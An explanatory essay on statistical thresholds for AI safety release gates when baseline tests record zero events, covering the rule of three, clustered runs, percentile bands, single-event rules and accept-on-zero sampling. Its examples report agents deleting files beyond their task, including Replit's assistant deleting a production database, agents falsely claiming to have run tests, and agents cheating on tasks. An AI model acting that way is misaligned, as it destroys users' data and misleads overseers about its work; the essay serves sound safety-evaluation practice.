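# Setting thresholds for safety metrics when the observed baseline is zero

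## What zero events in a baseline do and do not show

A behavioural safety metric measures how often an AI system does something it should not. The system may be a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions, or an agent, which is a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a file system or a browser. Before releasing a new version, developers test it in many trials, called runs. A grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the unwanted behaviour occurred in each run. Each recorded occurrence is an event, and the event rate is the number of events divided by the number of runs.

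Developers sort a metric's possible values into bands, such as "normal", "investigate" and "block". They often set the borders using results from earlier releases, the baseline population, and treat values outside the usual range as abnormal. Some metrics serve as release gates, which stop a release when the value crosses a threshold. Others are report-only metrics, which inform the people deciding on the release but cannot block it by themselves. A gate can wrongly stop a release whose true event rate is acceptable, called a false block, or wrongly let through one whose true rate is unacceptable, called a missed regression.

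Suppose a developer tests an agent that works on users' files and counts an event whenever the agent deletes a file nobody asked it to touch, for example by wiping the user's home folder while trying to clear a temporary one. The developer has shipped 20 releases and tested each on 500 runs without seeing an event, so the baseline is zero events in 10,000 runs. Release 21 then deletes one wrong file in its 500 runs. The usual range of past results doesn't help the developer decide whether to ship it, because every percentile of those results is zero. The new release has an observed rate of 0.2 percent, but whether that is a deterioration depends on the true rate of the earlier releases, which could have been above zero even though their tests found no events.

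### The upper bound for a clean result

Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this problem in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Suppose radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue stand out on a scan, that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, the expected number of reactions among 167 patients would be only 0.25, and the chance of seeing none would be 78 percent, so the report is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

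To turn a clean result into a statement about the rate, let p be the true event rate and n the number of runs, and assume that the runs are independent of one another. A single run passes without an event with probability 1 − p. All n runs pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

For 500 runs this comes to 0.7 percent if the true rate is 1 percent, and to 61 percent if the true rate is 0.1 percent. A clean result therefore counts heavily against the higher rate and hardly at all against the lower one. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean result has dropped to 5 percent:

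(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when surgeons were claiming zero mortality in their series of keyhole operations.

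The exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.60 percent for 500 clean runs and 0.03 percent for all 10,000. For the 167 patients it gives 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old contrast agent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, and gets 0.57 percent. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would still produce no events on that set 59 percent of the time.

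The "95 percent" describes the method. If the true rate were exactly 0.60 percent, about one in 20 tests of 500 runs would record no events. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 0.60 percent, which would require a prior view of which rates are plausible. The single rate that best fits a record with no events is still zero, not the upper bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Quigley and Revie, from reliability engineering, who consider that estimate inadequate for anyone who wants to be careful about risk.

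One can also solve the formula for n after choosing a tolerable rate, the highest event rate that the people responsible will accept in use. A tolerable rate of 1 percent requires 299 clean runs, a figure that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses as a stopping rule. Passing this rule supports the claim that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero, because a system with a true rate of 0.5 percent passes 22 percent of the time.

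The textbook interval for a proportion is useless when the baseline has zero events. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate used for p. When that rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, therefore advises the exact binomial calculation whenever events are few or absent.

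Statistical software usually uses the exact calculation, but it may report a two-sided 95 percent interval instead of a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5 percent for a true rate above the interval and 2.5 percent for one below it. With zero events, the true rate can't lie below the interval, so only the upper 2.5 percent applies. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95 percent" interval in its Prism software is therefore a 97.5 percent interval, and that a user who wants the one-sided 95 percent bound should request a 90 percent interval. The formula is the same, with 0.025 in place of 0.05, and the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of 3.7.

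| Clean runs | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.74% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% |

The difference is modest, but a developer who compares one release's two-sided bound with another's one-sided bound will see a change where there is none. All bounds below are one-sided unless marked otherwise.

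### What pooling the releases assumes

The two figures for the running example, 0.60 percent and 0.03 percent, differ by a factor of 20, so it matters which one applies to release 21. If all 20 earlier releases had the same event rate, 0.03 percent is an upper bound on that rate. They may well not have, because each release can differ from the last in its training, tools or instructions.

If the rates differ between releases, the pooled figure still bounds their average, but not each individual rate. Nineteen releases with a rate of exactly zero and one with a rate of 0.60 percent would have produced a completely clean baseline one time in 20, so the bound for any particular past release stays at 0.60 percent. Release 21 contributed no runs to the baseline, so the 10,000 clean runs bound its rate only if it is assumed to resemble the earlier releases. A developer who has changed only the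 wording of a help message can reasonably assume this. The case for the assumption is much weaker after a new round of training, and the purpose of the test is to find out whether the new release still behaves like the old ones.

### Independent runs, realistic conditions, an attentive grader

Even for a single release, the bound holds only if the runs are independent, the test resembles actual use, and the grader would detect an event if one occurred.

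Runs most often fail to be independent because prompts are repeated. Suppose the developer's 500 runs consist of 50 different prompts, each repeated ten times, and suppose that 2 percent of the prompts users write cause the agent to delete a wrong file every time, while all other prompts never do. The true event rate is then 2 percent. A test with 500 separate prompts would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of including none of the bad prompts. With 50 prompts, that chance is 0.98^50, or 36 percent, and repeating them doesn't lower it, because a harmless prompt is harmless all ten times. If the developer treated 500 clean runs as independent, they would state a bound of 0.60 percent, when the correct bound from 50 independent observations is 5.8 percent.

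Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when repeated runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 when repeated runs of a prompt always agree. With m repeats per prompt, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get an effective sample size. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty, for agents run up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool-use tasks. At those values, 50 prompts repeated ten times are equivalent to about 135 and about 63 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 2.2 and 4.6 percent. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is a first approximation,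 and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. The correlations also come from task success, and rare misbehaviour may cluster more or less than that.

A developer cannot estimate a correlation from a baseline in which every run records zero, because the results do not vary. The developer has to take the value from another metric or make a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

Repeating each prompt more times helps little, because the effective number of observations per prompt can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding more prompts does help. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for a budget of 400 runs and a typical mix of variances, running 100 tasks four times each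 gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. But separate prompts can be near-duplicates. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped benchmark prompts by similarity of meaning and found that treating each one as independent systematically overstates the sample size.

The pooled baseline can have the same problem. If the developer used the same 500 prompts for all 20 releases, as is natural for comparing them, the 10,000 runs cover only 500 prompts. At worst, the pooled bound is then 0.60 percent.

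A related mistake is to count events in one unit and runs in another. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the public technical summary) for Anthropic's Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all, and reported four cases in which the model's output was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Those four cases are prompts, and readers can't work out from the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. When a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last reply, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

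A clean result bounds the event rate only under the conditions of the test. To apply the bound to deployment, the developer must assume that the agent is no more likely to misbehave in deployment than in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which works out what can be certified from all-zero records of agents attempting dangerous multi-step tasks, calls this the transport assumption and notes that the audit itself does not test it. The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader catches only half of the events, the bound for 500 clean runs doubles to 1.2 percent.

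### Three meanings of a recorded zero

Ecologists distinguish several kinds of zero. Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues (2019), in *What does a zero mean?*, call a zero structural when the system rules the event out, as when an insect never feeds on a given plant species. A zero is random when the insect does feed on the plant but happened not to attack the sampled specimens. False zeros come from the study itself, through an inexperienced observer or a visit at the wrong time or place.

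In the file-deletion test, the agent may be unable to delete files because the developer gave it no tool to do so or because the operating system refuses the command. This is the only case in which the true rate is zero, and the evidence for it is the system's design. Clean runs alone can't establish a zero rate, because the 95% upper bound after n clean runs is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

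Zero events can also mean that the agent does delete the wrong file, but too rarely for the test to detect. Every test has a detection floor, a rate below which it cannot reliably record an event. For 500 independent runs, a 95 percent chance of at least one event requires a true rate of 0.60 percent. This equals the upper bound from zero events in 500 runs because both come from the same equation. At a true rate of 0.01 percent, a test of 500 runs would record no events 95 percent of the time, and even a test of 10,000 runs would record none 37 percent of the time. An agent with that rate would still delete about 100 wrong files in a million runs.

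The remaining possibility is that the test cannot register the behaviour. The test folder might contain only the files the task concerns, leaving nothing else to delete, or the grader might read the agent's closing summary and not the commands it executed. A zero from such a test gives no information about the rate, and the upper bound computed from it is wrong, however many runs were done.

Blasco-Moreno and colleagues note that the distinction between a structural zero and a false zero can be subtle and depends on the question under study. Likewise, if an agent's test environment denies it permission to delete anything, a count of zero deletions is a structural zero for users whose systems also deny that permission, but a false zero for users who grant it.

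The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a single event can. If the grader was right that release 21 deleted the wrong file, then this release is capable of the behaviour and the test can detect it. That does not prove that the rate has risen. Even at a true rate of 0.01 percent, 500 runs would produce at least one event about 5 percent of the time, and the pooled baseline, if its assumptions hold, is compatible with any rate up to 0.03 percent. Any rate between those two figures is therefore compatible with both the 20 releases without an event and the one event in release 21.

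## Why percentile ranges fail when every baseline value is zero

Developers usually derive a "normal" band from how much a metric has varied in the past. Suppose an agent sometimes tells its user that it ran a program's tests when it did not, and that over 20 releases the rate of these false reports ranged from 2 to 6 percent, with a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The developer could set the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 20 values, or add two or three standard deviations to the mean. SolarWinds, which makes network monitoring software, calls the second method a "dynamic baseline". Its software collects readings for a week, then sets a warning threshold two standard deviations above the mean and a critical threshold three above it. For the false test reports, these thresholds would be 6 and 7 percent. If the values follow a bell curve, a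 release whose behavior has not changed has about a 2 percent chance of crossing the warning threshold and about a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the critical one.

### The recipes applied to 20 zeros

In the file-deletion test, all 20 past values are zero, so the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile runs from 0 to 0. The mean and standard deviation are also zero, so the mean plus any number of standard deviations is zero. Splunk's *Ensuring Success with ITSI Threshold and Alert Configurations Part 2*, a guide to another monitoring product, describes one more option, which sets the threshold at the lowest past value plus a multiple of the difference between the highest and lowest. This threshold is zero too, because both the lowest value and the difference are zero.

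The bootstrap, a popular way to estimate uncertainty without assuming a bell curve, also fails. It draws many new samples from the existing data, putting each value back after drawing it, and measures how much the result varies between samples. With 20 zeros to draw from, every new sample consists of 20 zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Drawing from the 10,000 individual runs or increasing the number of new samples gives the same interval.

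Even when the data vary, the bootstrap needs more than 20 values. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI evaluations and found that in nearly all of them, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Arawjo advises against using them with fewer than 100 data points. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, did contain the true value as often as stated on continuous and rating-scale data. It adds random noise to each value it draws, but the usual rule scales that noise to the spread of the data, so it adds none when every value is zero.

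The textbook confidence interval also has zero width when every baseline value is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, where some models' error bars disappear. They recommend the Wilson score interval, which for 500 runs with no events extends from 0 to 0.76 percent, close to the exact two-sided upper limit of 0.74 percent. The Wilson interval gives a usable range for the event rate, but not for the next test result, which varies by chance even when the rate stays the same.

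### A rule that nobody chose

A band from 0 to 0 makes any event abnormal. Release 21, with its one deleted file, falls outside the band and would be blocked if the band were used as a release gate. A developer may have good reasons to want such a rule for some behaviours, but here the rule comes from the zeros in the baseline, not from any such reason. A developer who picks the 95th percentile accepts a false alarm on about one unchanged release in 20. With a baseline of zeros, the frequency of false alarms depends on the true event rate, which the developer does not know.

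The middle band, "investigate", disappears as well. When the warning and critical thresholds are both zero, a release with one event is classed as "block", the same as a release with 50 events. If the software flags values at or above the threshold, instead of only those above it, it will also flag every release with no events.

The problem remains after the first event. Suppose the developer investigates the deletion, ships release 21 anyway and adds its result to the baseline. The 95th percentile of 20 zeros and one 0.2 is still zero. The mean is now 0.01 percent and the standard deviation 0.04 percent, so the critical threshold is 0.14 percent, and one event in the next 500 runs will again exceed it. If releases 22 and 23 also record one event each, both methods flag them. Release 24 can then record one event and pass, because three of the 23 earlier releases also recorded one and the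 critical threshold has risen to 0.23 percent. The agent may have behaved identically since release 21, and the behaviour now counts as normal only because the developer kept shipping it. If blocked releases never enter the baseline, however, it will contain only clean results and the band will stay at zero permanently.

### Strictness that depends on the size of the test

A test of n runs cannot record a rate between 0 and 1/n, so the smallest rate it can record above zero is 2 percent for 50 runs, 0.2 percent for 500 and 0.02 percent for 5,000. If the percentile range ends at zero, a release passes only when none of the n runs shows the measured behavior. If the true rate is above zero, the chance of passing shrinks as the number of runs grows.

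| True event rate | Flagged after 100 runs | Flagged after 500 runs | Flagged after 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | almost always |

With this band, testing more thoroughly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the developer raises the number of runs per test from 500 to 5,000, and the agent's true failure rate has been 0.01 percent all along. There was a 37 percent chance that all 20 past tests would be clean, so the baseline of zeros is not surprising. The larger test now has a 39 percent chance of flagging an agent that has not changed. If the developer instead cut the test to 50 runs, a release that deletes a wrong file in 1 percent of runs would pass 61 percent of the time.

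A zero-event rule can avoid this defect if the length of the test is set along with it. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robot arms. Before the experiment, they required 95 percent success and no safety aborts, which are emergency stops after an unsafe motion. On the hardest task, every attempt produced between 3 and 16 aborts in 100 episodes, so none qualified. They also note that 100 episodes without an abort would only have put a two-sided upper bound of 3.6 percent on the abort rate. A program that aborts in 1 percent of episodes has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 episodes without an abort, but less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500. Anyone who knows the length of the test can calculate this and object in advance. With a percentile band, a decision about the testing budget may change the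 strictness in the same way without anyone noticing.

### Twenty releases and the 95th percentile

Even if the past values had varied, there would be too few of them. The 95th percentile in question belongs to the whole population of releases that the developer might produce under similar conditions, 95 percent of which lie below it. Any one release has a 0.95 chance of lying below it, and m independent releases all do so with probability 0.95^m. The largest of m past values therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with probability

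1 − 0.95^m.

With 20 releases, the probability that the worst value is at or above the 95th percentile is 64 percent. In the other 36 percent of cases, a band that ends at the worst value will flag unchanged releases more often than one time in 20. The probability first passes 95 percent at 59 releases.

Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula, after a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general version, which also covers limits set at the second-largest value, the third-largest and so on. For limits set at the largest value, *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the required sample sizes as 14 for an even chance of reaching the 95th percentile, 59 for 95 percent confidence of reaching it, and 299 for the same confidence about the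 99th percentile. With one result from each monthly release, a developer would need almost five years to collect 59 results and almost 25 years to collect 299. By then, the oldest results would describe systems that have little in common with the current one.

A limit based on 59 values is also unstable. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation with 1,000 samples of 59 values each. The largest value exceeded the 95th percentile in about 940 samples, near the 952 predicted by the formula, but these largest values ranged from 22 to 132. Two developers with equally good data could get limits that differ by a factor of six.

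By the same reasoning, the 20 zeros reveal little about the true 95th percentile. If 14 percent of releases recorded at least one event, 20 releases in a row would still record none 5 percent of the time. The baseline is therefore consistent with up to one unchanged release in seven recording an event, so the true 95th percentile may be 0.2 percent or more, even though the observed one is zero. All this assumes that the releases are independent draws from one population, which is probably not true of successive versions of an agent, each built on the last.

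### Where the headroom comes from

SolarWinds' *Troubleshoot baseline thresholds* explains that the company's monitoring software shows an error message instead of computing a threshold when the standard deviation is zero. Its example is an inactive disk volume whose read and write activity is always zero. Nobody can tell from that record whether a reading of 1 is bad or a reading of 1,000,000 is still fine.

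The company's general introduction to thresholds gives a less careful example, in which a network node has a mean packet loss of 0 percent, a warning threshold of 3 percent and a critical threshold of 4 percent. Packet loss cannot be negative, so the mean is exactly zero only if every reading is zero, and both thresholds would then be zero too. The example works only if the mean is a small positive number rounded down to zero.

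Grafana's *From results to thresholds*, a guide for users of its load-testing tool k6, sets a nonzero limit for a metric observed at zero. It recommends running the test once without limits, then adding headroom to the results to allow for normal variation. An observed 95th-percentile response time of 320 milliseconds becomes a limit of 500, about 55 percent higher, and an observed error rate of 0 percent becomes a limit of 1 percent.

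That explanation makes sense for response times, which vary between requests, but it cannot account for the 1 percent. Increasing zero by 55 percent still gives zero, and a record without errors contains no variation from which to estimate an allowance. The number seems to depend on how serious a failure would be, since the guide suggests 0.1 percent for payment flows and 1 percent for less critical parts of a service, even though both might have error-free test results. A developer who has judged how serious a failure would be can set a tolerable rate without consulting the baseline.

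Random variation could justify a limit slightly above zero, but much lower than 1 percent. If the true rate of wrong deletions were 0.03 percent, the upper bound from the pooled baseline, a test of 500 runs would record two or more only about 1 percent of the time. A predictive band, which covers the number of events the next test would probably show if nothing had changed, would therefore allow about one. The k6 limit, which requires a rate below 1 percent, allows four. A release with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass that limit 89 percent of the time and then delete about 5,000 wrong files in a million runs. Grafana presents the 1 percent limit as a matter of judgement. It is a reasonable starting point for a web service, where a browser can repeat a failed request, but it is arbitrary for file deletion.

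### What is common and what is acceptable

A percentile describes what is common in the baseline population, but a safety decision depends on what is acceptable. Splunk similarly says that the thresholds its product computes from history separate "normal" from "abnormal", though people tend to read them as separating "working" from "broken". SolarWinds advises customers who understand a metric to set its thresholds by hand, because a calculated baseline contains no information about what is crucial in their environment.

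The gap can be very wide for AI agents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest share, 0.8 percent. At the high end, Faisal (2026) reports 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Some of the cheating resembles the running example. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

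Whether an agent counts as normal depends on which models the developer chooses as the baseline population, and percentiles can't show which choice is right. With these 20 models as the baseline, the 95th percentile is about 51 percent, so a new agent that cheated in half of its runs would count as normal. If the developer used only the four best OpenAI models, none of which scored above 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon would be far outside the range at 8.0 percent, although its score is unremarkable among the 20.

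The choice of test matters as much. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a benchmark of cheating called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the lowest score on it is 11 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the next lowest is 39 percent. Gray Swan's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent. An 11 percent result is therefore the best on CheatBench but would look alarming beside the best models in Gray Swan's tests.

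When all 20 baseline values are zero, a single deletion counts as unusual, whether the agent removed an empty temporary file or a user's only copy of a thesis. The deletion's rarity doesn't indicate how bad it was or how often users could tolerate one.

### Cardiac troponin

Doctors have used a percentile limit for troponin, a protein that their instruments could barely measure. Troponin leaks from the heart muscle into the blood when the muscle is injured, and a high level helps doctors diagnose a heart attack. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Frequency histograms of three high‐sensitivity cardiac troponin assays in a reference population* that a value above the 99th percentile of a healthy population indicates injury. To find that percentile, a laboratory has to measure troponin in healthy people, whose blood contains very little of it.

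Most healthy people had no measurable troponin on the older assays (laboratory tests). According to *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, the newer "high-sensitivity" assays must, by definition, be able to measure the protein in at least half of healthy people, and repeated measurements at the 99th percentile must have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 10 percent or less.

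A 99th percentile can be calculated even when most healthy people have undetectable troponin, as long as the top 1 percent have readable values. If fewer than one healthy person in 100 has a readable value, the percentile lies below the detection limit, and any measurable troponin counts as abnormal, just as any deletion does when compared with 20 releases that had none. Poor precision was also a problem. *Establishment of a reference interval for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* notes that first-generation assays lacked both the detection limit and the precision recommended for early diagnosis.

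Better instruments removed this obstacle. Lippi and Sanchis-Gomar (2018), in *"Ultra-sensitive" cardiac troponins*, put the detection limit of the latest generation at less than a hundredth of that of the first commercial assays. *Analytical Performance of the New Sysmex High-Sensitivity Troponin T Assay*, for example, describes measurements on 1,004 donors, more than half of whom had readable levels. The 99th percentile was 14.4 nanograms per litre, and the coefficient of variation at that level was 4.3 percent. The sample exceeds the 299 that Wilks' formula requires, as do the separate groups of 503 men and 501 women. However, *Critical appraisal of the 2020 ESC guideline recommendations* describes reference populations large enough for sex-specific limits as sparse.

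Laboratories could keep using the percentile because the new assays detected differences between people whose earlier results had all looked the same. A developer cannot directly do the same with the file-deletion test. A more sensitive instrument can measure smaller differences in the concentration of a substance in blood, but each run of the test either contains a wrong deletion or does not.

Even with readable values, researchers still had to choose which population to use. Aw, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *High-Sensitivity cardiac Troponins in Cardio-Healthy Subjects*, warn that undiagnosed disease among supposedly healthy volunteers affects the limit unless researchers screen them strictly. They examined 779 people with cardiac MRI before accepting them as healthy, and obtained limits similar to the published ones. A common level is also not always harmless. *The role of biomarkers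 in the diagnosis and risk stratification* cites a study of 1,499 people in the community, in which the 820 with detectable troponin were more likely to die or suffer cardiovascular events in the following years.

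## The view that a single event should block a release

Some developers would choose to block any release that records an event in its test, regardless of earlier releases' results. This single-event rule would block release 21, which deleted one wrong file in 500 runs. A percentile band built on 20 zeros also flags any release that records an event, although nobody decided that it should.

### The case for zero

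The rule is most appealing when a single event can do irreversible damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a working system, although its instructions forbade this. Even if an agent behaves well in 499 runs out of 500, the owner of the deleted database has still lost it. Someone who considers such an event unacceptable, however rare, will reject a threshold that allows a few.

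One confirmed wrong deletion also proves that the agent can delete the wrong file, which was still uncertain after 10,000 clean runs. The best single estimate of the rate from release 21's own test is 0.2 percent, which would mean 2,000 wrong deletions in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, but it seems fair to ask those who want to ship to show that.

The rule is also simple, because anyone can check whether a count is zero without a statistical model or an agreed estimate of the rate. If the limit is three events, a team whose release recorded four can argue that four is hardly different, but that argument is harder to make when the limit is zero and the release recorded one.

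### Safety as a hard constraint

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University come close to this view. They tested 15 models as agents on GAIA and on τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They scored each agent's consistency, robustness and predictability and averaged the three into an overall reliability score. They left safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. They treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

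For an agent with a spotless record, any event is a deterioration, so under this principle a single event blocks the release. The principle is harder to apply to an agent that already commits some violations, because its score will often fall by chance on a retest. The paper suggests that organisations could require minimum safety scores before moving an agent from a closed trial into production, but it does not propose a threshold of zero violations. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, the team's post about the work, adds that they report safety separately because they are still working out how to measure it.

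The measure has two parts. One is compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the constraints on a written list, such as a ban on cancelling a booking without the customer's consent. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent broke any. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, an agent that skips an identity check has broken a constraint even if the caller is the account holder.

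The harm score covers only the tasks with violations. Each takes the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means less harm. The two parts combine as

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

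A developer who wants to enforce a rule of zero has to look at the count of violations, because a rounded safety score can hide one. In the *Benchmark* table for GAIA on the Princeton team's dashboard, 13 of the 15 agents show a safety score of 1.00, but only five of them also have a harm score of 1.00. Any violation weighs at least 0.25, so the other eight, with harm scores of 0.50, must have committed at least one, and rounding hid it. GPT-5.5 is among the eight, although Princeton's *Agent* page for the model also shows its GAIA safety as 1.00. Release 21 would show 1.00 too, because one deletion of the highest severity in 500 runs gives a safety score of 0.998.

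Even the five clean records are limited evidence. The team ran each of GAIA's 165 questions five times. Zero violations would put the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.36 percent if all 825 runs were independent, and at 1.8 percent if repeats of a question always gave the same result.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the front page of the dashboard, averages each agent's harm scores on the two benchmarks. The best average is 0.88, so every agent committed at least one violation. A single-event rule covering all the constraints would have blocked all 15 agents, both the one with an average compliance of 0.99 and the one with 0.67.

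### Accept-on-zero sampling

Manufacturers developed the single-event rule long before anyone tested an AI agent. A buyer who cannot inspect every bolt in a batch inspects a random sample. In accept-on-zero sampling, the buyer accepts the batch only if the sample contains no defects. Nicholas Squeglia's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans*, a well-known industry handbook, gives tables of sample sizes for this method.

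The US Department of Defense adopted the rule after decades of using a different one. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the department, traces the change. The Army's 1942 sampling tables were based on an "acceptable quality level", the average defect rate that a buyer would accept. They protected suppliers from having lots rejected that were better than this, which in today's terms means they limited false blocks. A typical plan might accept a lot with three defects in the sample and reject it with four. Over the years, contractors came to believe that the department would tolerate substandard goods, and Congress and the public came to believe that it would willingly pay for them. In 1986 the department ordered its staff to remove acceptable quality levels from specifications, and in 1987 it allowed only accept-on-zero plans.

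The history gives mixed support to the claim that zero is hard to bargain over. Allowing some defects did invite haggling over the number. As late as 1991, one official letter recommended lowering the limits in steps, with every limit of two becoming a limit of one. But a limit of zero was also hard to apply. The department gave little guidance on how to use the new plans, and contractors and government inspectors fell back on inspecting every item, which was expensive. Richter and Lorber recommended working harder to control the production process so that fewer defects arise.

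One clause of MIL-STD-1916, the standard that followed in 1996, makes a lot acceptable only if a sample of the size listed in a table has no nonconforming units (Integrated Publishing, *MIL-STD-1916*). But the standard's scope statement encourages suppliers to offer process controls in place of prescribed sampling (Document Center, *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product*, which lists the standard as current).

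In procurement, the rule applies less widely than its simplicity suggests. Liuzza and Pap write in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* that the plans are mainly for inspecting quality characteristics, not for establishing how well a product performs, and that the requirement does not apply to destructive tests. The standards organisation ASTM publishes a civilian guide, based on MIL-STD-1916, that excludes cases where screening the product is not feasible.

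That exclusion matters for AI because a developer cannot sort an agent's future runs the way a supplier can sort bolts. If a lot of bolts fails, the supplier can inspect every bolt, remove the bad ones and deliver the rest, so a false block means some extra sorting. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to have a person or a program check every deletion before the agent carries it out. Without such a check, a false block holds up the whole release, at least until the developer has changed or retested the agent.

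### What the rule does to good and bad releases

The tolerable rate determines whether the rule is wrong to block a release or to pass one. For example, a developer might accept one wrong deletion in 10,000 runs but not one in 1,000.

| Runs | False blocks at 1 in 10,000 | Missed regressions at 1 in 1,000 | Missed regressions at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 5% | 61% | 0.7% |
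| 3,000 | 26% | 5% | almost none |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.7% | almost none |

No test size gives good results in both of the middle columns. At 3,000 runs the developer catches 95 percent of the releases at 1 in 1,000, but blocks a quarter of the acceptable ones. To keep both errors at 5 percent, the unacceptable rate has to be about 58 times the acceptable one, because

ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

Changing the number of runs changes which two event rates the single-event rule can tell apart, but not the ratio between them. A larger test that allows one or two events can tell apart rates that are closer together.

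As with the percentile band, larger tests produce more false blocks, from 5 percent at 500 runs to 39 percent at 5,000. A team under pressure to ship is therefore less likely to be blocked if it does only 100 runs, but a test that small passes nine in ten releases with a true event rate of 1 in 1,000.

False blocks also add up when developers apply the rule to many behaviours. Suppose an agent has 30 safety metrics, each with an acceptable true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 500 runs of its own. The release passes only if all 15,000 runs are clean, which has a probability of 0.9999^15,000, or 22 percent, so the rule blocks 78 percent of such releases. To cut that to 5 percent without changing the tests, the developer would need a true rate of about 1 in 290,000 on every metric. The calculation assumes that events on different metrics are independent. If the same releases tend to fail several metrics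 at once, the rule blocks fewer releases.

A developer who blocks most acceptable releases will presumably start to grant exceptions, and a rule with frequent exceptions is no longer hard to bargain over. Retesting is a less visible way around the rule. If the team may change a line of the instructions and try again, a release with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of passing on the first attempt, 85 percent within two attempts and 94 percent within three, even if the changes do nothing. To prevent something similar, MIL-STD-1916 allows the government to stop accepting a product after a long run of defects until the supplier has removed the causes. Sampling then resumes at a stricter stage.

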